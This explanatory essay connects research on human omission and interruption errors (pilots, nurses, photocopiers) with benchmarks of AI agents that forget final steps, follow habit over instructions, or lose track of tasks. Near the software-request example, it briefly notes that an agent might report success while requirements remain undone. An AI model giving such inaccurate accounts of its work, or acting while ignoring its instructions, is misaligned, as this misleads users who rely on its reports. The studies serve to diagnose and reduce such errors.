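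If the structure of the task causes the error, changing the structure should work better than encouraging people to be careful. Using the same game, Byrne and Davis later tried praising good players, reporting poor performance and retraining players. Errors fell with practice in every condition, but none of these measures reduced them more than practice alone. In another version of the game, players had to switch off the Tracker before they could complete the task, and the error disappeared. A bank machine that returns the card before the cash works on the same principle.

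However, the Phaser studies counted only this one error. Li and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to judge whether postcompletion errors differ from others. Having to remember letters might also have made people forget steps in the middle of the procedure. The version without a postcompletion step is better evidence that the step's position matters, because it changed only the point at which players had to switch off the Tracker.

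Li and colleagues also distinguish steps that belong to the task from steps that a device adds to it. Recording a television programme always requires a starting time, but some video recorders also require the user to switch to a "Start" mode first. Li and colleagues suggest that the preceding step is a weaker cue for these added steps, so people have to remember them more deliberately. This resembles isolation, the second feature in the table. Software work has many such steps, like regenerating a file after changing its source.

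### A shelter without a lock

In *ASIWorld* (October 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues report what looks like a postcompletion error in agents. They had 14 agents play a new survival game for seven hours. Each agent used a different model, but all ran in the same harness, Claude Code, with the same instructions and tools. The agents' characters shared one world, where they had to find food and rest, and could make tools, build houses and fight monsters in a dungeon.

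A shelter in this game has 37 pieces, from the foundation to the furniture, and building one takes hundreds of trips to gather and carry materials. A counter shows how many pieces are in place. The owner can also fit a lock to the door, which takes only two units of wood and one of stone, but the lock is not one of the 37 pieces. The game's housing guide covers the shelter and the lock on the same page.

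Nine agents started building and five finished all 37 pieces. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted the lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached 37/37 and moved on to other activities, leaving the door without a lock. Lin and colleagues suggest that a counter helps an agent stay focused during a long job, but that the agent may overlook a small final step the counter doesn't include.

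As in the Phaser game, the lock comes after the main goal, and the full counter is a false signal of completion, like the last copy coming out of the photocopier. Mittal's finding that formatting rules about the end of a response could be especially fragile is consistent with this. The number of actions doesn't seem to explain which agents forgot the lock. Sonnet and Astra, which forgot it, took 18,439 and 2,637 actions during the session, while the three agents that fitted a lock took between 1,935 and 14,607.

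But each agent had only one seven-hour run, and a second might well give a different result for any of them. Lin and colleagues say that repeated runs are still necessary. Even if all five agents had the same chance of leaving out the lock, two omissions in five runs would be compatible with any chance from about 5 to 85 percent.

Sonnet and Astra also probably did nothing wrong. Their instructions were to read the guide and play the character, and they chose their own goals after the introductory lessons. Nobody asked them for a lock, so leaving it out wasn't a dropped requirement. They may have forgotten it or decided that other things were a better use of their time.

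Even if the agents did forget the lock, it was both the last step and the only one without a counter, so we can't tell from the result which of the two mattered. Changing the game could separate these explanations. The missing counter would be the likelier one if agents fitted the lock reliably when the counter ran to 38, and the lock's position would be likelier if they fitted it reliably when they had to do so before putting on the roof.

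Lin and colleagues also compare these omissions with errors that the game reports. Every agent whose character began to starve eventually found food and ate it. Every builder that had a site rejected eventually found a good one, although MiMo-V2.6-Pro collected 468 rejections first. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight later completed an item or won another fight. Agents left much more undone when the game gave no such signal. Ten of them learned to sow, harvest and cook, but none cooked more than one basic kind of meal. Twelve agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots.

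This comparison makes recovery look a little better than it was, because an agent counted as having recovered if it eventually succeeded, however many attempts it needed. Some of the omissions may also have been sensible choices, since a character has to eat to carry on but doesn't need a second kind of meal. The difference is still what one would expect if agents depend on cues. A rejection adds a description of the problem to the agent's context just when it has to decide what to do next, while a door without a lock adds nothing.

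### Turning to the usual heading

Dismukes describes how pilots can follow a routine instead of an instruction they have heard and understood. Suppose pilots taking off from a certain runway almost always turn left to a heading of 300 degrees when they reach 2,000 feet. Before takeoff, the controller tells one crew to turn to 330 instead. The crew intend to do so, but at 2,000 feet they are busy with several other things and set 300 without noticing the mistake.

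Psychologists call this habit capture. An observer would probably classify it as a commission error, because the crew did turn and the heading was wrong. It is also on the list of features that lead to omissions, because the crew never made the turn they had intended. Dismukes thinks such a step is vulnerable both because the crew have to remember something new and because everything around them reminds them of the old action.

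In *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, Freed and Remington explain habit capture in a way that designers can use to predict where it will occur. Recalling that today's heading is different takes some of a person's limited mental resources. If she doesn't use them, she acts on the default assumption that today is like any other day. That assumption is usually correct, so the error appears only on the rare day when it isn't.

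In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason estimates that about 40 percent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. Most do no harm. He recalls a library user who took out his wallet at the exit turnstile, as if to pay, although he knew he didn't have to. But in 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. The driver told the inquest he hadn't had in mind that he was driving a double-decker.

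A change of routine can also make people skip a habitual step without doing anything else in its place. At some airlines, the captain calls for the flaps right after the checklist that follows engine start, before the airplane moves. If there is slush on the taxiway, the crew may wait until they reach the runway, so that the wheels don't throw slush onto the flaps. By then they have lost their usual cues, because they finished the checklist long ago and have left the place where they normally set the flaps. Dismukes points out that the crew have turned a habit into something they must remember to do, perhaps without realising it. The captain who landed with his wheels up after an unusual straight-in approach had lost his cue in much the same way.

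An analyst should expect the old action when the usual cue is present but the required action has changed, and an omission when the action is the same but its cue is gone.

### Agents that carry on without a task

Training is a kind of practice for a language model, which learns to produce the responses that usually follow in a given situation. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether agents follow their assigned task or simply continue as the situation suggests. They took 400 moments from agents' work in three simulated settings (household chores, science experiments and online shopping) and replaced the task description at each moment with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, its surroundings and the available actions, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have revealed the task. The prompt allowed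 it either to act or to ask for clarification.

Five models each gave ten responses at every moment. These are the percentages of responses in which they acted instead of asking what the task was:

| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
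| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

In some responses, the model mentioned that the task was missing and then acted anyway, so acting doesn't mean that it failed to notice the problem. Whether it acted depended more on how strongly the situation suggested a next step. In the household setting, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 percent of responses when there was an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted in 28.9 percent.

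This experiment is not a close parallel to habit capture. The crew in Dismukes's example had an instruction but followed a routine instead, while these models had no usable instruction. Some of the models' actions may also have been reasonable guesses. An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf has some reason to think the book belongs there, though asking would have been better.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer. They kept the situation the same but changed the task so that the action in the original record would be wrong. For example, the record might show an agent choosing a blue product, while the new task asks for red. If the model still chooses blue, it has repeated the old action despite a clear instruction. They trained open models on recordings of successful work and repeated this test during training. In most settings, models repeated the wrong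 action more often as training went on.

Qwen3-8B still made the error after being trained on examples in which the agent restated its task before acting. In one case, the model had to put two cellphones in a safe and was standing at a drawer, holding one of them. It correctly wrote that two cellphones had to go in the safe, then put the phone in the drawer. A pilot who reads back "330" to the controller and later sets 300 makes a very similar error. In both cases, having the right instruction was not enough because a more familiar action was available.

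The model's history, though, came from a run with another task, so it contained actions leading up to the drawer. A crew turning to 300 degrees has no such history from the current flight, only the memory of earlier flights. The model's error could therefore come from its training, from the earlier actions in its context, or from both. Training probably plays some part, since the error became more common as training continued while the test cases stayed the same. But the models in this experiment were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues had trained them on narrow sets of tasks. They did not run the replacement test on GPT-5.6-Sol.

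Their explanation for the effect of training is plausible. Suppose a recording ends with a purchase. A model can learn to predict the purchase by comparing the product with the request, but it can also learn that a purchase comes next once the size and colour have been chosen. Both methods give the right answer in these recordings, so nothing in training favours the one that uses the request. Liu and colleagues found that, as training went on, the models' attention (the weight their internal calculations give to each part of the input) shifted away from the words of the task and towards the current surroundings. This is weaker evidence than the replacement test, because later parts of the input can also carry information about the task.

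Liu and colleagues then changed the training to make models use the task. Prediction loss measures how improbable a model finds a given response. Let *r* be the loss on a recorded response when the prompt contains a similar but wrong task, divided by the loss on the same response when it contains the right one. If the model is using the task, the response should seem less likely with the wrong one, which makes *r* larger. They measured *r* for each example before training, called it *r*₀, and added a penalty during training:

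penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log *r*₀ − log *r*)

The penalty applies only when the model has become less sensitive to the task than it was at the start. On tasks unlike those in training, average success across the three settings rose from 42.5 to 47.6 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1 to 52.6 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8 to 40.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. These modest gains support the explanation, but they measure success on whole tasks and don't show how many of the remaining failures came from omitted requirements.

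### Scoring a software request

An analyst could score a request to an agent in the same way as the photocopier example. Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to let customers download their invoices, with a button on the website and the same button in the mobile app. Dates on the invoices should put the day first, although the rest of the site puts the month first. The agent should also update the help page and, when everything works, delete the test invoices it created.

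| Requirement | Features that put it at risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Download button on the website | None, because this is the main goal | 0 |
| Same button in the mobile app | Repetition | 1 |
| Day before month in dates | Departure from routine | 1 |
| Updated help page | Isolation, concealment | 2 |
| Test invoices deleted | Isolation, concealment, position near the end | 3 |

The help page counts as isolated because the button works without it, and as concealed because the agent may never need to open that file. The test invoices are hidden in a database, and the agent can delete them only after it has finished using them. By this count, the owner should check for leftover test invoices first.

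The scores give every feature equal weight, and nobody has shown that this is right for people, let alone agents. The experiments by Liu and colleagues might justify a higher score for the dates. Every other page the agent reads puts the month first, so the usual format is in its context each time it writes a date. Using that format would be a commission error, like that of the crew that turned to 300 degrees. There is less reason to worry about concealment, since none of the agent experiments described here tested it.

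A researcher could test the ranking by giving the request to several agents many times and counting what was missing, then moving the deletion to a different point in the job and counting again. The results would also depend on which requirements the agent's automated tests covered. If the tests check both buttons, a missing one produces an error message, and the agent will probably fix it. But the tests could all pass while the old help page is still online and the test invoices are still in the database. The agent would then have good reason to report success, because no message would alert it to either omission.

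## What interruptions do to an unfinished procedure

In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew were taxiing for takeoff at Detroit while other tasks and a runway change kept interrupting their preparations. They never set the flaps, and they didn't complete the checklist that would have alerted them. A warning circuit that should have caught the error also failed. The airplane crashed shortly after leaving the ground, killing all but one of the people on board. *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2009) uses the accident to show what can happen when people don't return to an interrupted task. An interruption can put almost any step at risk, even one like setting the flaps, which an analyst who scored the steps as Reason suggests might not have picked out because it is familiar and has a fixed place in the procedure.

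Resumption means returning to an unfinished task at the right point. It can fail because the person forgets to go back, or because she goes back but has lost her place.

### How a goal gets buried

In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue that goals are ordinary memories, which people forget in the ordinary ways. In explaining how people recover a goal they have put aside, they reject the assumption of many earlier theories that the mind keeps its goals in a stack, where finishing the top one uncovers the one beneath. If the mind worked that way, hanging up the phone should bring the interrupted work straight back to mind.

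The theory starts from the premise that whichever goal is most active in memory directs what a person does. How active a goal is depends on how often she has brought it to mind and how long ago she formed it:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here *m* is the goal's activation, *n* is the number of times she has brought it to mind, and *T* is its age in seconds. Doubling *n* raises *m* by 0.69, and quadrupling *T* lowers it by the same amount.

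Suppose a pilot spends a second and a half reminding herself that she still has to set the flaps. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can bring a goal to mind about ten times a second, so she does this about 15 times (*n* = 15), and the goal's activation is ln(15 / √1.5), or 2.51. After seven seconds, its activation has dropped to 1.74. A radio call then gives her a new goal, which she also spends a second and a half rehearsing. When the radio goal is seven seconds old, its activation is 1.74, and that of the flaps goal, now 14 seconds old, is 1.39.

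The pilot may still remember the flaps, because activation also fluctuates at random from moment to moment. With the amount of noise that Altmann and Trafton use, the older goal would still be the most active about a third of the time. But if a new goal arrives every seven seconds for a minute, eight newer goals compete with the flaps, and the chance falls to about 2 percent. The seven-second interval comes from a puzzle used to test the theory, not from a cockpit, so only the general pattern matters here. The newer goals cause most of the drop, since time alone weakens a goal quite slowly after the first few seconds.

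Thinking longer about the flaps at the start would strengthen that goal, but a heavily strengthened goal stays active after the pilot has dealt with it and interferes with later ones. Altmann and Trafton calculate that spending one to two seconds on each goal is about right when a new one arises every seven seconds. People solving the puzzle spent about 2.4 seconds on each goal, including the time they needed to work out the next one.

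In this theory, a cue brings a buried goal back. In the example, a cue would have to add about 1.1 to the activation of the flaps goal to make it as active as the newest goal. The cue can do this only if the pilot linked it to the goal beforehand, for instance by looking at the flap lever while thinking that she still had to move it. Cues work less well when they are linked to many goals.

Altmann and Trafton explain postcompletion errors differently from Byrne and Bovair. In Byrne and Bovair's model, a finished goal loses activation only when something else takes up that activation, which leads to the awkward prediction that people with less on their minds should make more of these errors. Altmann and Trafton avoid this prediction by letting every goal decay with time. They agree that the main goal cues the step that follows it, and they infer that people would usually forget such steps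 if they hadn't learned to use another cue, such as the step just before.

If links have to exist before the interruption, a warning should help, because it gives people time to make them. Trafton and colleagues (2003) warned some participants eight seconds before an interruption and gave others no warning. Those with the warning prepared more, judging by what they said aloud, and resumed the task faster. The others got faster with practice, so people can adapt even to abrupt interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people interrupted during a planning puzzle took longer to recover a goal when they had put it aside for longer, as the formula predicts, and also when the interruption was more complex. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) fits a version of the theory to Einstein and McDaniel's key-pressing task.

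### Forgetting to go back

Speed doesn't show whether people remember to return to a task, though, and in many studies of interruption they can't forget the unfinished task because it stays on the screen. Dodhia and Dismukes removed it from the screen. Students answered 20 blocks of 11 multiple-choice questions on a computer, each block on one kind of material, such as vocabulary or mathematics. In five of the blocks, two seconds after a question appeared, the background changed colour and a block of a different kind replaced the current one. After finishing the new block, students had to press a key to return to the old one. If they didn't, a screen reading "Loading next section" appeared for 2.5 seconds and the computer went on to the next block. The students had practised all this beforehand.

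| Condition | What students saw | Interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No pause and no reminder | 48% |
| Pause at the start | A blank screen for 4 seconds before the interrupting block | 65% |
| Reminder at the start | A message for 4 seconds asking them to remember to return | 65% |
| Pause at the end | 8 to 12 seconds before the next block, with a countdown | 88% |
| Message at the end | "End of interruption" added to the loading screen | 90% |

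The interrupting block usually took less than two minutes, yet without help students went back only about half the time. Afterwards they could explain the instruction and said they just hadn't thought of the unfinished block. They could still return at any point during the next block, and about half of all successful returns happened then, all during its first question. It seems the start of the wrong block reminded some students, and those it didn't remind never remembered.

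The reminder at the start told students what to do, but it worked no better than a blank screen of the same length. Dodhia and Dismukes conclude that students lacked time at that point to form an intention. The message "End of interruption" didn't mention going back, but it appeared when students could act on it. Timing seems to have mattered more here than wording, although this is only one kind of task.

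The two highest figures come with caveats. Only 15 students had the long pause at the end, and the experimenters tested them after the other groups. The 90 percent comes from a separate experiment in which 24 students saw the message after three of their five interruptions. After the other two, they went back 52 percent of the time, so the message didn't teach them to remember without it. Dodhia and Dismukes also can't say whether the message worked by reminding students of their intention or by making the end of the interruption easier to notice.

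Whether a pause helps depends on when it comes. Finstad and colleagues (2006) found that breaks in the middle of the ongoing task made people worse at remembering an intention. The pauses that helped the students came when they had to form the intention or act on it.

Dismukes sees the same error in cockpits, where flight attendants, gate agents and mechanics interrupt the long sequence of steps before engine start. A common mistake is to go on to the next task after the interruption and leave the interrupted one unfinished. Interruptions are so frequent that pilots may do little to help themselves remember the unfinished step. When they turn back to the instruments, they see reminders of many remaining tasks, but often nothing that clearly shows how far they got with the interrupted one.

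### Going back to the wrong place

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still make people lose their place. They taught 300 students a seven-step procedure, with one step for each letter of UNRAVEL. At U, students judged whether a character was underlined or in italics; at N, whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it; and at R, whether a character was red or yellow. After L, they began again at U. Each answer belonged to only one step, so a response showed which step the student believed she was on. About once every six steps, students were interrupted and had to type a few characters before continuing.

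Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds raised students' rate of sequence errors on the next step from 1.8 to 5.8 percent, and those lasting 2.8 seconds raised it from 2.0 to 4.3 percent. The rate was back to normal by the step after that. Interruptions did not make students more likely to give a wrong answer on the step they had chosen, so they could still do each step as well as before and had only lost track of which one came next.

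The decay in the formula above can't explain this on its own. Typing two letters took about 2.8 seconds, roughly as long as an ordinary step, so it allowed no extra time for decay. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step normally helps to activate the next, and that even a moment's typing disrupts this.

Interruptions cause some omissions in this task, but the threefold increase in sequence errors includes repeated steps as well as skipped ones. Right after an interruption, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one, while at other times skipping was more common. Repeating a step can be just as dangerous, as when a nurse gives a dose twice.

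In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2010) watched 98 nurses prepare and give drugs on six wards of two Sydney hospitals. They recorded each interruption and procedural failure, and identified clinical errors by comparing what the nurses gave with the patients' medication charts. Each interruption was associated with about 12 percent more procedural failures and 13 percent more clinical errors, and errors tended to be more serious when there were more interruptions.

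This was an observational study, so it can't show that the interruptions caused the errors. A complicated set of drugs takes longer to prepare, leaving more time for interruptions, and also gives the nurse more chances to make a mistake. A very sick patient may mean both more questions from colleagues and more difficult prescriptions. The UNRAVEL experiment avoids this problem because the computer decided when to interrupt, but its steps were trivial and mistakes had no real consequences. The two studies support each other to some extent because their weaknesses differ. Still, the hospital figures include errors such as a wrong dose, and don't show how many steps nurses left out.

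### Interruptions that change an agent's task

The person who interrupts an agent is usually its user, often to change the request. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested such interruptions with 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each request to be incomplete, contain a mistake or include an unnecessary condition. A message from the user then corrected the request after the agent had taken about 60 percent of its usual number of actions.

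When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed about 55 percent of tasks within another 30 actions, and the weakest completed about 23 percent. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. Much better models were available by late 2026. The figures don't show how much harm the interruption did, because Zou and colleagues compared them only with runs in which the agent never received the message. Many of these tasks may have been too hard even without an interruption, and checking that would have required runs in which the agent had the full request from the beginning.

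Agents in this test had to change course by following instructions in the message, but they didn't have to switch to another job and return to the first one later.

### Five unfinished jobs in one conversation

In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can do that. They built 200 tasks from the histories of 19 Python projects. Each task begins with a request based on the original bug report or proposed change. Later requests, many based on reviewers' comments, add to it. In one version of the test, the agent receives all the requests for the main task in a row. In the other, requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same project come between them. A typical interrupted session has 22 requests and returns to the main task three times.

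Each task has its own copy of the project, and every request names the folder to use, so work on one task can't overwrite the code of another. The agent also doesn't have to remember to return to a task, because the next request sends it back. In this respect it is more like the UNRAVEL students than the students who had to press a key. The five tasks do share a conversation, which contains the earlier requests and the record of what the agent has done. Hidden tests then check the main task, and the agent gets credit only if every test passes.

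| Agent (model and harness) | Solved without switching | Solved with switching | Loss in points | Loss, nearby interruptions | Loss, distant interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 | 13 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 1 | 11 |
| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 | 12 | 15 |
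| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 | 11 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 | 10 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Average | 45.7% | 34.2% | 11.5 | 8.1 | 14.9 |

All seven agents did worse with the other tasks mixed in, solving about a quarter fewer tasks on average. Each agent attempted each version only once, so a loss of six points (12 of 200 tasks) could be partly chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a fall in all seven.

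It is much less clear that the interruptions themselves caused the lower scores. Sessions with five tasks are far longer than sessions with one, and by Chang and colleagues' counts, the agents processed between 3 and 12 times as many tokens in the switched sessions. In a longer session, the model has more text to search and the harness has more occasions to use compaction. More can also go wrong before the agent submits its work, and some of the failures were sessions that ended too early. An agent might have lost just as many points if it had finished all the other requests first and then done the main task without a break. Switch-SWE doesn't include that comparison, which would separate the effect of switching from the effect of length.

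The scores don't measure omissions either, because a failed test counts the same whether the agent left a requirement out or got it wrong. To tell the two apart, Chang and colleagues looked at individual sessions. In one, DeepSeek was working on Click, a library for building command-line programs. These programs can have options called flags, and a flag's default value can be "true". The first request was for Click to replace a default of "true" with a special value, except for simple yes-or-no flags. A later request extended the rule to defaults that a function calculates. Without interruptions, the agent applied the exception to both kinds of default and passed every test. In the switched session, it added the exception only to the new code for functions. The old code still replaced "true" for every flag, and four of the seven tests for the new behaviour failed, although the agent's own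 checks had passed.

This is a good example of a missing requirement with no signal to alert the agent. It is weaker evidence about interruptions, because the agent had treated the first request as finished before the other tasks arrived. The agent may have made its mistake then, and the interruption may only have made it less likely to discover the mistake.

Another failure is easier to attribute to the other tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol passed every test without them. With them, it returned to the right folder in a project called Moto and made the repair there. When submitting, however, it looked for changes in all five folders and didn't produce a usable submission for the main task. The agent had retained what the repair required but lost track of which work it was supposed to submit.

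### Nearby and distant interruptions

Chang and colleagues also compared interruptions from nearby and distant parts of a project. For half the main tasks, each interrupting task involved changes to other files in at least one of the same folders. For the other half, the interrupting tasks shared no folders with the main task. Every agent lost more points when the interruptions came from distant parts of the project, with an average loss of 14.9 points compared with 8.1 for nearby ones.

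Altmann and Trafton's theory suggests the reverse for people. If two tasks resemble each other, the same cues will tend to be linked to both, and a cue that brings several goals to mind is less helpful for finding the right one. The UNRAVEL experiment did not support this idea. During the longer interruptions, half the students typed letters that were also answers in the main task, and half typed digits. Altmann and colleagues had expected the letters to be worse, partly because they made it harder for students to keep a finger on the key for their last step. The type of character made no difference to the students' sequence errors.

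So people did no worse after similar interruptions in that experiment, and agents did better after nearby ones. These results don't really conflict. A student learns nothing about the next step by typing a letter, but an agent that repairs a neighbouring file may read code it needs for the main task, which could make up for some of the confusion. Chang and colleagues consider this possible but note that they haven't shown it. The agents' interruptions were also all coding tasks in the same project, so even the distant ones were similar to the main task in the sense that matters for people.

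The groups also contained different main tasks. Without switching, the agents solved roughly as many tasks in each group, so the distant group's tasks weren't harder in general, but they could have been harder to resume for reasons other than the distance of the interruptions. Pairing the same main task with nearby interruptions in one session and distant ones in another would settle this.

### Sorting the conversation by task

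Chang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by adding two components to the OpenCode harness. The first is a router that assigns each request to a task and shows the model only the parts of the conversation that concern that task or related ones, along with any shared instructions. If the router's confidence is too low, it leaves the whole conversation in place. The second component keeps a short record of each task's goal, constraints, progress, remaining work and open questions, and gives it to the model when the model returns to that task.

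| Tasks solved in switched sessions | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode alone | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| With the router | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| With the router and the task records | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| For comparison: OpenCode alone, no switching | 46.5% | 49.0% |

With both parts, the two models did about as well in switched sessions as they normally did without interruptions. The addition made almost no difference to single-task sessions, so it doesn't seem to have made the agents better at coding in general.

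The router accounts for most of the gain, and the memory-for-goals theory suggests a possible reason. A person can't remove newer goals from her memory, so she needs a cue strong enough to overcome them, whereas a harness can remove the competing material. The comparison is limited because text in a model's context doesn't fade with age as a goal does, although later text can interfere with the model's recall of it. Removing other tasks also shortens the context, so the router's success is equally consistent with the other tasks confusing the model and with the context being too long.

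It is harder to say how much the task records contribute. Adding them to the router raised DeepSeek's score by 4.5 points (nine tasks) and GLM's by 2.0 points (four tasks). Chang and colleagues never tested the records without the router, so they might do more or less on their own. The router version also included an instruction to preserve every task's requirements and unfinished work during compaction, and some of the gain may come from that. A harness designer who can use only one of these measures can't tell from the results which to choose.

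The records do separate what the user asked for, what the agent's tools returned and what the agent merely claimed, which the Click case suggests could be useful. An agent that had wrongly treated a requirement as finished would find it listed, when it resumed work, as a claim with no test result behind it.

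## Reminders and procedures that block the next step

Chang and colleagues gave their agents task records, which serve as reminders and arrive just as the agent returns to the task they describe. Many reminders people use come at a worse moment or leave out something important. In his 2002 paper on omissions, Reason proposed five criteria for a good reminder. The right-hand column applies them to the cyclist who wants to buy bread on her way home, supposing she has left a "Bread!" note on her fridge.

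| Criterion | What the reminder has to do | Does the note on the fridge do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuity | Attract attention at the critical time | No. It stands out only when she is in the kitchen |
| Contiguity | Be close to the step in time and place | No. She needs it as she passes the bakery |
| Content | Tell her what to do | Yes |
| Context | Tell her when and where to do it | No |
| Countability | Let her check how many steps remain | It doesn't matter with only one thing to buy |

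A note on her handlebars reading "Buy bread at the bakery" would do much better.

Reason's own evidence for these criteria is indirect. In Albert's summary, 147 undergraduates listed how they remembered things they had to do, most commonly with Post-it notes, diary entries and lists. Ten academic psychologists then judged how well each method met the five criteria. Reason found that the students' most popular methods generally met the criteria best. But the study did not count what the students forgot, and they may like Post-it notes because the notes are cheap and close at hand.

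Experiments provide better support for content and context. Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998), in *Prospective memory: When reminders fail*, repeatedly reminded some people of something they had to do when a target appeared. Reminders that mentioned both the target and the action worked best, while those that mentioned only the target worked no better than no reminder. So telling someone to "remember the word rake" doesn't help much if she may forget that she has to press a key. Mittal's closing reminder, which helped language models only a little, didn't name a specific formatting rule either.

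People still forget many tasks even when they have a good cue. In *Prospective memory in the ICU* (2013), 24 nurses worked the first 40 minutes of a simulated morning shift in intensive care, with eight tasks to remember. They remembered 64 percent of tasks when there was a conspicuous visual cue and 50 percent when there wasn't. With so few nurses, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 14 percentage points.

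### Plans that name the cue

People can also prepare a cue in their heads. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that" an implementation intention. For example, someone might plan "I will take my pill after I eat breakfast" rather than just "I will take my pill today." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, someone with an if-then plan will do better than someone without one about 68 percent of the time. The tests measured whether people achieved goals of many kinds, so the figure doesn't show how many forgotten steps these plans prevent.

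Naming the cue probably helps because it links the task to the cue in advance. Someone who plans only to take her pill today has to think of it unprompted. If she has already connected the pill with breakfast, finishing breakfast can remind her. As the last section explained, Altmann and Trafton's theory also requires a cue to be linked to a buried goal in advance if it is to bring that goal back. *What influences the selection of contextual cues when starting a new routine*, a study of how people fit new tasks into their day, cites evidence that plans work best when they specify both the cue and the task. It also suggests putting a new task between two existing ones, where the end of the first is a strong cue and no established habit competes with the new action.

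The plan can still fail if the cue never comes or doesn't remind the person when it does, as often happened in the diary study that Dismukes reports.

### A hint at the right moment

The students who forgot to return to an interrupted block did much better when a message appeared at the end of the interruption. Timing matters for postcompletion steps too. Lee (1992) found that a static cue, one that stayed in view throughout the task, did not significantly reduce postcompletion errors. Chung and Byrne (2008) also found no reliable effect from a static cue, but Jones (2012) reports that their prominent hint just before the last step eliminated the errors completely. However, Li and colleagues (2005) did reduce the error with a simple static cue.

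Li and colleagues later found that people made significantly more postcompletion errors when an interruption came just before the last step than when it came anywhere else. At that point the main goal has just been met and no longer prompts the remaining step, and a reminder shown at the start of the task would have come much earlier.

Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2008) point out that a hint that appears every time has to be blatant to work, that it may annoy people, and that they may stop noticing it. They proposed using a person's eye movements to predict when she was about to make the error. Ratwani and Trafton (2011), in *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, turned this idea into a working system, which can warn people only when they need it.

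### Designs that need no memory

Reordering the steps so that nobody has to remember the last one works even better. Byrne and Davis did this with the Tracker, and some bank machines do it by returning the card first. Ratwani and colleagues consider this the most effective solution but say it isn't always feasible in large, complex systems. Sometimes the order can't change, as with a photocopier, which has to scan the last original before anyone can take it back.

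The designer could still hold back the copies until someone lifts the lid. This would be a forcing function, a design that makes the next action impossible until the required step is done. In machines, engineers often call this an interlock. Software can have forcing functions too. GNU's *TODO dependencies* describes an option in Org, a program for notes and task lists, that stops users from marking a task as done while any of its subtasks is open. Users can also make the subtasks follow a fixed order. But Org checks only the labels, so a user who marks a subtask as done without doing it can still close the whole task.

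Reminders can come close to forcing functions. In *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders*, Cheung, Weir and colleagues (2012) concluded that reminders were more likely to change what clinicians did if they appeared automatically or required a response. If a reminder requires a response, a clinician can still respond without following it, but she can't overlook it.

An alarm does not block the next action, but it makes the omission hard to miss. Nowinski and colleagues describe a cockpit warning that calls out "Gear, Gear", loudly enough to capture the pilots' attention, when they have forgotten to lower the wheels. The warning also names the step they missed. Alarms can also be the last defence against a disaster. Dean and Pruchnicki (2008) describe a crew who made the same omission about 21 years after the Northwest crew at Detroit, but their alarm sounded and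 they stopped safely.

People come to rely on alarms, which is a problem when an alarm fails. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 participants prescribed medicines on a computer. They made omission errors, meaning they failed to avoid a prescribing error, in 49.1 percent of cases without any alerts, 8.3 percent when the system gave a correct alert, and 77.8 percent when the system was on but failed to give an alert. Participants apparently took the absence of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe. An alarm can therefore prevent most of the omissions it detects while making people more likely to miss the rest, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it fails.

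### PM-Bench: nudges and to-do lists for agents

In *PM-Bench*, published in July 2026, Genglin Liu and Saadia Gabriel tested several kinds of reminder on language-model agents. They adapted Virtual Week, a board game in which participants in psychology studies go through imaginary days and have to remember errands. The agents' week has 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three everyday activities. It also has to select any actions that are now due from a menu that includes actions due later and decoys that are never due.

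The week contains 81 scored tasks. The scene shows when some are due, but for others the agent has to check the clock, its email or one of nine other sources. Eleven updates cancel or change earlier instructions. Liu and Gabriel confirmed that an agent could complete every task by checking everything at the right time.

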